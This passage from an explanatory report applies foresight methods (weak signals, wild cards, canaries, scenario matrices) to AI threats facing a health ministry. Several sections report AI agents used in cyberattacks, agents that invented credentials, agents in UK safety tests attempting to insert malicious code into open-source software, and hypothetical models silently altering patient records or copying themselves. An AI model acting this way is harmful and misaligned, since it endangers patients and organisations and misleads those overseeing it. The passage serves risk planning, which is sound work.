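| A sense of turbulence | AI is changing fast and hospitals depend on computers | Pay someone to keep watch |
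| A known source | The danger would come from agents that can break into networks | Find out which hospitals are weakest |
| A concrete shape | Agents have broken into real organisations, and investigators know roughly how far they got | Separate the backups; rely less on any one supplier |
| Worked-out responses | Which defences exist and what they cost | Train staff and buy equipment |
| Predictable results | How much each defence reduces the damage | Carry out a full plan with a budget and dates |

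The early measures take few resources and keep options open, so a false alarm does little harm. But the scheme is harder to use than it looks. Hiltunen finds it difficult to say how strong a signal is, and she cites a critic who complained that Ansoff offered no research to support his ideas. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, add that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition.

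AI threats can also develop faster than the ministry can respond, so the right moment to act depends on how long the response takes as well as on how much anyone knows. If separate backups take 18 months to install, and only 10 months pass between the third stage and a wave of attacks, the ministry has to start on the backups at the second stage, when it knows much less.

### What stops a signal from reaching a decision

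Ansoff later described three filters between an event and an organisation's response to it. The surveillance filter is what the organisation watches and the methods it uses. The mentality filter is what its people are prepared to believe, given their experience. The power filter is what those in charge will accept. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explain in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* that managers who would lose importance if a signal were true tend to neglect or delay it.

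At the health ministry, a report of AI agents breaking into a company's network might be lost at any of three points. The scanning team may read medical journals but not system cards. If an analyst does find the report, her director may have heard ten years of exaggerated claims about AI and assume this is another. If he believes it, the head of computing, who chose the password system that every hospital shares, may put the item last on a long agenda.

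Hiltunen suggests using more varied sources, hiring people from different backgrounds and devising strategies that do not threaten anyone's position. The third is the hardest, because replacing the password system will embarrass the person who chose it, however tactful the ministry is. Ilmola and Kuusi describe another way past the power filter, called bootlegging, in which a few enthusiasts work on an idea without their managers' full knowledge until its promise is clear. Bootlegging may suit a new product better than a threat, because an analyst preparing for an attack in private can't separate a hospital's backups by herself.

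Wider filters also let in more noise. Ilmola and Kuusi also propose that group discussion deepens the analysis of a signal but narrows the range of signals a group considers, because people settle on a shared view. If so, a scanning panel should collect private judgements before it meets, as the conservation scan does.

### Separating the signal from its interpretation

Hiltunen distinguishes between the signal, the issue and the interpretation. The signal is something anyone can see, such as a news article, a rumour or a photograph. The issue is whatever is really happening, and the interpretation is what somebody takes the signal to mean. This avoids the common habit of treating weak signals as messages from the future that only need to be detected. She adapted the scheme from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who distinguished the word "dog", the animal, and the idea that the word produces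 in a listener's mind.

Each of the three can grow without the others. Hiltunen calls it hype when the signals multiply while the issue stays small, and censorship when the issue grows while someone suppresses the signals. Both are likely with AI threats. A security company has a reason to publicise attacks that its products can stop, and a hospital that has paid a ransom has a reason to keep quiet. The number of reports can therefore make a threat look larger or smaller than it is.

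Hiltunen advises looking for the primary signal, which comes from the issue itself. For an approaching asteroid, the primary signal is a spot of light in a telescope. The newspaper articles that follow are secondary signals, which people produce from their own interpretations.

A scanning team could apply this by recording the signal, the issue and the interpretation separately for each item. Suppose an insurer stops covering damage by AI agents in its hospital policies. The signal is the new wording. The issue might be a rise in claims, or a cautious lawyer copying a clause from another firm. A team that writes only "insurers expect AI attacks on hospitals" has recorded its interpretation without the evidence behind it.

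### Why most alarms are false

Even a skilled team will raise mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 items and 10 of them precede a real threat. The team flags 80 percent of those 10 and only 10 percent of the other 990. It therefore flags 8 real items and 99 false ones, 107 in all, and the share that is real is

8 / 107 = 7.5 percent.

The team can truthfully say that it catches four threats out of five. The official who receives its warnings can truthfully complain that more than nine in ten come to nothing. The calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds:

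odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that an item is real start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which makes them 8 to 99.

A second team, working independently with the same rates, then examines the 107 flagged items. On average, it keeps 6.4 of the 8 real threats and 9.9 of the 99 false ones. The share that is real rises to 6.4 / 16.3, or about 39 percent. But the first team missed 2 of the original 10 real threats and the second discards another 1.6, so together they lose 3.6.

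The improvement depends on the two teams judging independently. If both read the same news story and share the same assumptions, the second will tend to repeat the first team's mistakes. In the extreme case, it approves all 107 items, and the share stays at 7.5 percent while everyone feels more confident. Hiltunen's survey of 118 people who work on the future gives some reason to worry about this. The respondents rated other futurists among the best sources of weak signals, and she warns that people who scan one another can strengthen a "collective blindness".

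The result also depends on how rare real threats are, which nobody knows for AI. If only one of the 1,000 items were a real threat, the first team would still flag about 100, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those would be real.

We can use these numbers to work out when each of Ansoff's graduated responses is worth its cost, a calculation he did not supply. After the first filter, there are about 13 flags for every real threat, so a measure applied to all of them is worthwhile if it saves more than 13 times its cost when the threat is real. A phone call to a hospital's IT staff might save that much. After the second filter, there are only about 2.5 items for each real threat, which can justify a much more expensive measure. The 91 items that the second team rejected should be kept on a watch list, because nearly 2 percent of them are real, compared with 1 percent of the items the scan started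 with.

### Ranking signals by their influence on one another

Some researchers try to choose among weak signals by asking which would set off the most others. *Navigating the winds of change* (Jabbour, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes a global project that did this for two international bodies, looking at the environment and human wellbeing. In a 2023 Delphi survey, 790 people from 132 countries suggested 1,200 early signs of change. Analysts sorted these into 29 clusters and, after workshops, drew up 280 candidate signals. Participants then rated how likely each signal was, how large its effects would be and how soon it might come, and a panel settled on 20.

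Next, 24 panel members considered every ordered pair of the 20 signals and scored how strongly the growth of one would promote or restrict the other, from +3 to −3. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 scores. The researchers put these in a table, or matrix, *M*, and calculated

total influence = *M* + *M*²

before rescaling the result. The squared term adds indirect effects. If signal A promotes B with a score of 2, and B promotes C with a score of 3, A gains 2 × 3 = 6 points of influence on C, even if the panel saw no direct link between them.

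Decision-making that ignores scientific evidence was the most influential signal, followed by philanthropy that undermines democratic values. AI's effect on human agency was among the five signals that the others influenced most.

A ranking like this can reveal connections that people miss when they judge signals one at a time. Jabbour and colleagues also recalculated it 10,000 times on resampled data, a technique called bootstrapping, and found that a few signals stood out by more than chance would explain. But the data are opinions, and resampling cannot show that they are correct. A panel of researchers may well agree that ignoring research has many bad consequences, and their agreement would make the result look stable even if they were wrong. The ranking also depends on which 20 signals are in the table, because it counts only a signal's influence on the others listed.

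Not all 20 signals are faint. The World Health Organization already counts antibiotic resistance, one of the 20, among the top ten threats to global health. Most of the shortlist had to score in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, so a signal that only a few people took seriously had little chance of being included. Items that at least five respondents had marked as wild cards were exempt from these thresholds. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what to watch first, but it doesn't show whether any of the 20 will happen.

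### AI-run cyberattacks, from warning to event

AI-run cyberattacks have gone from a weak signal to a strong one in about ten years. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven machines found and repaired software flaws without human help. In 2018 "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report by Miles Brundage and 25 other researchers, warned that AI would lower the cost of attacks that had needed skilled labour. In Ansoff's terms, the source of the danger was known at that point, but its shape was not, and nobody could say when it would arrive.

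The evidence became more concrete in April 2024, when a team at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent could exploit 13 of 15 known software flaws when given a published description of each, but only one without the descriptions. Readers could find the 13 successes alarming or be reassured that the agent depended so heavily on the descriptions.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had discovered two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's Claude models against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

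There were good reasons at the time to doubt this warning, though it looks unmistakable now. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup*, a digest from a professional body for accountants, includes some of them. Anthropic admitted that its model had made up usernames and passwords, and had claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public. Google's researchers had just concluded that existing AI attack tools were still at a testing stage and not very successful. An official had to weigh one dramatic case, described by the company whose product the attackers had used, against credible evidence that such tools often failed.

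The next signs were ambiguous in a different way, because a team could easily have filed them under the wrong threat. ICAEW's August *Cyber roundup* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute saw some AI agents take part in harmful activity, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open software project. This is evidence about how agents behave, which bears on loss of control at least as much as on criminals' use of AI.

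On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The following month the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a title far too explicit to count as a weak signal.

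By 2018 an attentive official could have known that attacks would become cheaper, and by late 2025 that serious attackers were using agents with some success. No public evidence in November 2025 showed that attacks would increase in September 2026 rather than in 2028. If a ministry had ordered its 18-month backup project on the day of Anthropic's report, the project would have been little more than half finished when the attacks increased.

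It could still have done a lot in those ten months without knowing what the signal meant. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. Fixing those problems was worthwhile even for someone who thought the AI threat was hype.

### How hindsight tidies the evidence

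Each sign seems to point to the next in the order just given, partly because we know the ending. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

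Intelligence analysts already knew a version of this problem, and Ansoff compared business surprises with military ones. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor showed that American officials had received relevant warnings, but that these were mixed in with many other signals that plausibly pointed elsewhere.

A timeline written afterwards leaves out those other signals. Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made images and recordings of real people, could decide the results, but researchers later found little sign that they had. A history of cyberattacks would leave out that warning, though it competed for the same officials' attention. In the earlier calculation, such a timeline would show the 8 real flags and omit the 99 false ones.

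The best protection is to record a dated judgement with a rough probability when an item first arrives, and to keep the items the team rejects. After a few years, the team can work out its hit rate and false-alarm rate instead of assuming them.

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in January, experts rated the likely severity of a list of global risks. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Economic confrontation between states, such as tariffs and sanctions, ranked first over two years.

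Ten months later the NCSC was reporting its marked rise. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the experts got AI wrong. They were comparing severity, and the AI incidents of 2026 have so far done less damage than wars and trade disputes. The survey lists cyber insecurity as a separate risk, so some respondents may have counted AI-run attacks there. The two-year period doesn't end until January 2028, and a rank can't be scored the way a probability can.

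The gap of 25 places between the two horizons is more revealing, because it shows that respondents did expect AI to do serious harm, but later. A planner who relied on the two-year list would have ranked AI near the bottom in the same year that attackers in several sectors adopted it. If the NCSC is right to expect repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, AI's 30th place on that list will look much worse.

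### Choosing warning signs in advance

Another defence against hindsight is to decide beforehand which developments would count as evidence. Several writers call such developments canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article that proposed three for very advanced AI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots can now answer complex queries, and people still disagree about what that implies. Such a list is of limited use unless someone has worked out what each achievement would lead to.

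*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to identify early warning signs, which it calls canaries. The organisers choose a particular event and ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it. They keep the questions within each person's expertise, for example by asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks for something important.

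For AI-run attacks, the health ministry's experts might have noticed in November 2025 that the agents kept inventing results. An agent that can't tell a real password from an imaginary one needs a person to check its work, which limits how many attacks a small group can run. Reliable self-checking would then be a bottleneck, and the ministry could have followed published measurements of it through 2026. Researchers can measure self-checking without waiting for an attack. If the sceptical director and the worried analyst had both agreed to the diagram, they would interpret progress in self-checking the same way.

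Cremer and Whittlestone also hope that canaries will give the public more influence over AI. An anticipated development gives citizens something specific to discuss before companies deploy it, and they point to Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a model.

They call the method a prototype. Their two examples, on voter manipulation and on machines that match people at most tasks, contain only their own suggestions. They also accept that it is very difficult to work out how future advances depend on one another. The method works only for an event that somebody has already imagined, so it belongs with issue-centred scanning and cannot replace an exploratory search. A developer may pass a milestone privately, and engineers may find a way around a bottleneck, for example by having a second agent check the first.

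But the arrows in such a diagram, unlike a ranking of influence, are claims that events can contradict. If agents stop inventing passwords and attacks do not increase, the experts learn that something else was holding attackers back and can redraw the diagram.

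## Wild cards: planning for unlikely events with large effects

Wild-card exercises help people imagine events that no diagram of canaries covers yet. In 1992 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California defined a wild card as a development or event that is fairly unlikely but would probably have a large impact. The name comes from card games, where a player can give a wild card any value.

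John Petersen, an American futurist, spread the term with his 1997 book *Out of the Blue*, but he used it more strictly. In *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from the book, he says a wild card must be global, affect people's lives directly, be beyond any single institution's control and move too fast for societies to adjust. He excludes women's move into paid work in the 1950s, because societies had time to adapt, and world wars, because at least the aggressor expects them. The last clear case he could find was the stock market crash of 1929 and the depression that followed.

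Few of the events a health ministry plans for would meet this standard. Even the attack of 2029 reaches only four countries. The 1992 definition is more useful for planning, because it only requires that an event look unlikely and do great damage to whatever the planner is responsible for.

### Black swans and ignored risks

People often confuse wild cards with black swans, a term Nassim Taleb made famous in a 2007 book. *Wild Cards* (Silva, 2013), a survey of research on the subject, lists three properties of Taleb's black swan: nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it, its impact is extreme, and people explain it afterwards as if they could have predicted it. Nobody can list black swans, because an event that someone has written down beforehand is a wild card.

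Whether an event is a black swan also depends on what the observer already knows. Europeans believed that all swans were white until a Dutch expedition reached Western Australia in 1697, but Aboriginal Australians already knew about black swans. Similarly, an AI company's staff may have watched an unreleased model do something that would astonish a health ministry. The ministry can turn some of its black swans into wild cards by talking to the company's staff.

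Other disasters surprise people who could have expected them. Petersen's list of wild cards included a global epidemic. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, some commentators called it a black swan, although many governments had written plans for a pandemic and some had rehearsed one. Silva describes a scheme by Oliver Markley that rates an event's credibility separately from its probability, so it can account for events that are likely and very damaging but that hardly anyone believes will happen. Hiltunen would drop low probability from the definition of a wild card. The definition seems to need only that people *judge* the event unlikely, since they may be wrong.

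Events that people have already warned about need a different remedy from events that nobody foresaw. If the ministry's own computing staff have warned for years about the shared password system, a workshop on imagining unlikely events will not help much, because the warning still has to get past the filters that Ansoff described.

### How to invent a wild card

Hauptman and Steinmüller's *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight* treats wild cards as invented stand-ins for surprises that nobody can analyse in advance. The planner assumes that the imagined event has happened and works out what would follow. Science fiction writers do much the same with an imaginary machine or discovery, and Hauptman and Steinmüller recommend that planners learn from them, as long as they keep their imagination under control.

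One way to start is to list the group's shared assumptions and then negate each one. The ministry's staff might assume that attackers want money, that hospitals can trust their software suppliers, and that nobody else can read encrypted records. If the first assumption is wrong, attackers might refuse a ransom, and a plan that relies on paying them would fail. The most useful assumptions to negate are often so ordinary that nobody thinks to list them, and an outsider may spot them sooner.

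Planners can also combine two trends that look harmless separately. Suppose hospitals let AI agents order their drugs, and most of these agents run on one company's model. A faulty update could then cause agents at half the hospitals in Europe to place wrong orders on the same night.

History is a third source of wild cards. *Wild Cards* (Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 2004), a German catalogue of imagined events, includes a chapter on historic wild cards and alternative history. A planner might borrow the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that was supposed to spread quietly across the early internet. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled perhaps a tenth of the connected computers. In a 2028 version, a student's AI agent could fill hospital networks with copies of itself, although the student meant no harm. This scenario is easier to defend to a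 sceptical director because something like it has already happened. But a team that borrows only from history will prepare mainly for repeats of past events.

### Scoring the list

Petersen scores a wild card's impact on factors including how fast the change comes, how far it reaches, how vulnerable the affected people are, how soon it might happen and how much opposition it would meet. The separate scores are more informative than their total. The ministry can use the speed score to judge whether it could still respond after the event began, and the reach score to judge whether neighbouring countries could help.

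Many organisations multiply an impact score by a likelihood score, which can badly understate the importance of wild cards. If both scores run from 1 to 5, a wild card with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 gets 5 points, and so does a nuisance with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1. Suppose the wild card has a 1 percent yearly chance of doing 100 billion dollars of damage, and the nuisance has a 90 percent yearly chance of doing 10 million dollars of damage. The wild card's expected cost is 1 billion dollars a year, over a hundred times the nuisance's 9 million. Rough estimates of probability and damage in dollars take longer to produce than these scores, but they would reveal the difference.

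### Dropping a wild card into a scenario

Silva reports that planners often use wild cards to test how stable a scenario is. They take a finished scenario and suppose that the event happens on a chosen date. In the British scenario "Slow Burn", where AI does little damage, the ministry might plan to buy AI from one reliable supplier and keep separate backups in case of an attack. The wild card could be that, in March 2028, the supplier finds that its model has been altering patient records for months and withdraws it overnight.

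The participants work through the first day, the first week and the first month, and note who would have to decide what. They soon find a flaw in the plan, because the backups contain the altered records and nobody knows when the alterations began. Backups that would have saved the hospitals in the 2029 attack are nearly useless here. The ministry could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping older copies and a log of every entry that AI has written or changed. A second supplier would help only if its product ran on a different model.

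The planner can then move the event to another scenario or another year. A plan that fails every time needs changing. If it fails only where hospitals depend on a single supplier, the ministry should watch that dependence. Sometimes the event makes the scenario implausible rather than causing the plan to fail, since few people would still describe AI as nearly harmless after March 2028. Wild cards are best added late, because the consistency checks used to build scenarios can remove surprises.

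Evidence on how well this works is thin. Silva found 71 relevant articles, and 65 percent of them were theoretical.

### Thirty unlikely events

It is easy to dismiss each wild card on a list as too unlikely to plan for. Suppose the ministry has 30 of them, each with a 2 percent chance of happening in any given year, and that they are independent, so that one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that at least one happens in a year is

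1 − 0.98^30 = 1 − 0.545 = about 45 percent.

Over five years it rises to 95 percent, so the ministry is almost certain to face at least one event on the list, even if each one is unlikely.

Wild cards are rarely independent, though. Many AI wild cards share a cause. A sudden jump in what the best models can do would make attacks on hospitals, thefts of models and self-copying agents all more likely at once. Suppose such a jump comes in one year out of ten. Each event has an 11 percent chance in that year and a 1 percent chance in each of the other nine, so the average is still 2 percent. The table compares this case with independence and with two extremes.

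| How the 30 events are related | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of three or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | 2% |
| A shared cause makes them all likelier in one year out of ten | 33% | 7% |
| All happen together or none does | 2% | 2% |
| No two can happen in the same year | 60% | 0% |

The expected number of events is 0.6 a year in every row. With a shared cause, the ministry gets more quiet years but is also about three times as likely to face three or more events in the same year. An emergency team sized for one crisis at a time would cope less well when events share a cause, even though the quiet years would make it look adequate.

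Wild cards can also trigger one another. In Petersen's example, an environmental disaster starts an epidemic, countries impose quarantines, and the airlines collapse. If 2 percent is the chance that each event starts by itself, such chains raise the expected number of events without changing the 45 percent chance of at least one. If each event triggers half of another on average, the expected number roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Petersen adds that even unrelated disasters do more harm close together, since the second hits institutions that the first has already exhausted.

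The 2 percent is a guess. If the true figure is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one event in a year falls to 14 percent, and if it is 5 percent, the chance rises to 79 percent. But a team can compare its guesses with the past. Thirty possible events, each with a 2 percent chance per year, would produce about 18 events in 30 years. If only two events of that size have hit the country's hospitals in the last 30 years, the average should be nearer 0.2 percent. The comparison is less reliable for AI, which is creating dangers that did not exist 30 years ago, but a team can still use it to catch guesses that are far too high.

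No ministry can write a plan for every possible wild card, but it can prepare for the consequences that many of them share. A cyberattack, a faulty update and a solar storm could each leave a hospital without its computers for a week. If 10 of the 30 events would do this, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 percent. Practising working on paper for a week is therefore much more useful than a plan for any one of the ten, and it may also help with causes that nobody has listed.

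### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Within hours, Anthropic published a proof by its own model. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and much of theoretical computer science relied on it.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which someone has to set on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. With *n* switches there are 2^*n* possible settings. Researchers had found methods much faster than trying them all, but the time these took still grew exponentially with the number of switches. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this. More exactly, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, the worst cases would always take at least about 2^(*cn*) steps.

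OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time: for any *c* > 0, it takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps on large enough puzzles. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that it can also count the solutions. The computer-checked version of the proof gives a slightly weaker time limit, but it still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

The disproof also ruled out a stronger form of the hypothesis. Many results have the form "if the hypothesis is true, there is no fast method for this other problem". They are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problem is hard. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his own papers might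 become irrelevant or need re-examining, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

The question of whether P equals NP is still open, because the new algorithm, though subexponential, is not fast enough to settle it. The result also does not directly break existing encryption. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have had subexponential methods for factoring for decades. According to Geekweek, the algorithm's enormous hardware requirements also severely limit its practical effect for now.

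This was not a wild card by Petersen's standard, since it changed hardly anyone's daily life, but it clearly was one for theoretical computer scientists. For at least some of them, though, it was not a black swan. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with three leading researchers, Paturi recalls his surprise, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, says he felt vindicated. A foresight team that consulted only Paturi would probably have thought the event much less likely than one that consulted Williams.

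A related warning had appeared in September 2025. In TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, the executive chairman of the security company Post-Quantum argued that AI on ordinary computers might help solve problems that people expected only quantum computers to crack. He was writing about encryption, not this hypothesis, and his company had something to gain from the worry. But a foresight team could have thought of the event by negating the assumption his article questioned, that problems experts consider hard will stay hard.

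The timing should interest planners more than the mathematics. Geekweek reports that both companies' models reached their proofs on 16 October, ten days before anyone published. If the lost assumption had been one that protects hospital records, the two companies would have known ten days before the hospitals. If one company had kept quiet, that would have done little to protect the hospitals, because the other had found the same thing on the same day.

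The health ministry can therefore use a harsher version of the event as a wild card. It imagines that the encryption on its patient records fails overnight, and asks how long it would take to replace that encryption in every hospital. If it would take three years, the ministry has found a weakness worth fixing even if the encryption never fails. It also learns that new encryption would not protect records that thieves have already copied.

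### Slow changes and snow leopards

Lists of wild cards favour events that happen on a particular day. Petersen deliberately excludes slow changes, but other writers include them without noticing. In a 2006 Journal of Futures Studies paper, *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, Hiltunen found that many of the examples other writers had called wild cards were gradual changes.

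Some of the worst AI threats may also be gradual. If hospital staff rely on AI for a little more of their work each year, they may slowly lose the ability to work without it, with no single day marking the loss. Defenders of wild cards can reply that scanning and scenarios already cover trends. That is a fair reply if an organisation does all three, but workshop participants will find a sudden catastrophe much more engaging to discuss than a slow decline in nurses' skills.

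Futurists often name surprises after animals, and the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using the future* (2025) has a chapter called "The animal kingdom of unexpected events". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has added the snow leopard, which its *Global Foresight 2036* defines as a development that attracts little notice but might have unexpected and critically important effects. The council's *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2024* included slow trends and known but underrated risks, so a snow leopard doesn't have to be sudden or unlikely, as long as people pay it too little attention.

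The Atlantic Council asks its younger staff, who may notice things that their older colleagues overlook, to find “snow leopards”. Their February 2026 list, *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in the decade ahead*, begins with technology companies that alter the course of conflicts. This matters for AI threats because an army that depends on a company's AI models also depends on the company's decisions about who may use them.

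The weak point is the word "underrated", because the staff have to judge both how important a development is and how little attention it gets. The Council could measure attention by asking the strategists it already polls for the same publication, nearly 450 in the 2026 edition, which candidates they had heard of, as the conservation scan does with its participants. The Council also says that snow leopards are not predictions, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the staff chose well.

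A planner can combine the two approaches by asking what effect a wild card would have after a slow change has continued for several more years. If a hospital's AI fails for a day in 2026, the nurses go back to paper records, but by 2031 the hospital may have few nurses who have ever used them.

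## Building a set of scenarios

The health ministry now has its scan results, a watch list of weak signals and a list of wild cards, but no scenarios. Its staff have to choose a few futures to write about from a very large number, because even nine yes-or-no questions about AI have 512 possible sets of answers.

### Four scenarios from two uncertainties

The quickest method takes an afternoon and builds scenarios from two critical uncertainties. GO-Science's *Futures Toolkit*, the British Government Office for Science's manual for officials, describes how to run it with at least eight to twelve people. They begin with ten or more critical uncertainties and turn each into a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two independent groups, for example technological and social ones, and pick or invent one overall line for each group. These two lines cross to make four quadrants,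 each of which is a scenario. Everyone works on all four, using the results of the horizon scan to describe work, politics and daily life in each. The participants then name the scenarios, taking care not to give the nicest name to the one they prefer.

Suppose the ministry chooses the strength of freely downloadable AI models as one axis and the balance between attackers and defenders as the other. The attack of 2029 belongs in the quadrant with strong models and attackers ahead. In the quadrant with strong models and defenders ahead, hospitals use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The other two quadrants have weak models and are easier to describe.

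A busy minister can remember four scenarios like these. But the two axes leave open whether hospitals still share one supplier, whether other countries would help during an attack, and whether nurses can still work on paper. The writers have to settle these questions, and they may be tempted to let everything go wrong in the worst quadrant and everything go well in the best. If they do, the ministry won't consider a future in which AI is dangerous but governments cooperate well. Libarynth's *2x2 Uncertainty* adds that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

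The two axes also have to be independent, or some quadrants will make little sense. Independent uncertainties are hard to find for AI. Experts GO-Science consulted in 2023, for example, linked higher capability to tighter control by big companies, weaker safety and less cooperation between states.

There is also no obvious best pair of uncertainties. GO-Science now uses six for AI, which make 15 possible pairs, and each pair would produce a different set of four scenarios. If the office had chosen capability and security, two of its five current scenarios would have had almost the same position on both axes, although unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

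Two axes work well for mapping scenarios that already exist. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) chart the five finished CFG scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They built the scenarios from nine uncertainties, however, and warn that the positions on the chart are approximate.

### Listing every combination

In morphological analysis, a team lists every combination of outcomes and then removes the ones that make no sense. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s, partly to look for new kinds of jet engine. GO-Science added it to its toolkit in June 2023 (*The new Futures Toolkit is here!*, 2023) and used it on AI the same year.

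If each of *n* uncertainties has two possible outcomes, there are 2^*n* combinations, which is 32 for five uncertainties and 512 for nine. Nobody wants to read 512 stories. The method is manageable because the team checks pairs of outcomes instead of whole futures. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of uncertainties, and each has four pairs of outcomes, so the number of checks is

4 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 2*n*(*n* − 1).

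Checking every pair of outcomes takes 40 checks for five uncertainties with two outcomes each, and 144 for nine. If two outcomes cannot occur together, the team deletes every combination that contains both, which is a quarter of the full list. Some contradictions appear only when three outcomes are combined, so a careful team also checks triplets. Each impossible triplet rules out an eighth of the full list.

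### How 32 British futures became five

GO-Science wrote its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts. The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well states cooperate. It gave each two extreme outcomes. Capability, for example, ran from gradually improving tools that answer requests under human supervision to an early form of general intelligence that sets its own goals. GO-Science calls these extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification", but they limited the combinations to 32.

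The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. Finally, the team restored the detail by replacing the extremes with scores from 1 to 5. For example, "AI 'Wild West'", a world with many moderately capable systems, has a 3 for capability.

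The team seems to have applied its consistency check fairly leniently, which was wise. The experts had also said which outcomes fitted together best, and they paired poor safety with both low and high capability. They thought that low capability might mean many different systems that are hard to regulate, and that with high capability, safety work would lag behind. If the team had kept only the best matches, no scenario with safe AI would have been left. Instead, three of the final five score 4 or 5 for safety, and four of the five go against at least one of the experts' pairings.

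The team had already removed far more combinations when it clustered its uncertainties. Twenty-seven uncertainties with two outcomes each have about 134 million combinations, and clustering reduced these to 32 before the team had checked any pairs. The access axis, for example, ran from a few big companies with scarce chips and data to many small developers with plenty of both. That axis could not represent a future in which chips are plentiful but a few companies still control everything. After comments from reviewers, GO-Science moved the supply constraints to the capability axis, and it separated job losses from the use of AI for a similar reason.

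The vote also had a weakness, because a set of scenarios is useful for the differences between its members, and people can easily overlook these when they judge candidates one at a time. GO-Science later merged two of the original five scenarios because their stories overlapped, as both dealt with AI that pursues the wrong goals. A computer search for the most varied set would have missed this overlap, since the two scenarios had very different scores on access, safety and use. It would probably be better to let experts compare whole sets, with a paragraph on each scenario. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so somebody would have to prepare a shortlist of sets.

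### The five scenarios of 2026

The 2026 edition from the Government Office for Science uses six uncertainties. The table shows what the lowest and highest scores mean for each, followed by the scores of the five scenarios.

| Uncertainty | 1 means | 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental work | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
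| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries control the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control; misuse is severe | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | Regular use, but in limited areas and with little autonomy | AI is everywhere and acts with great autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
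| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
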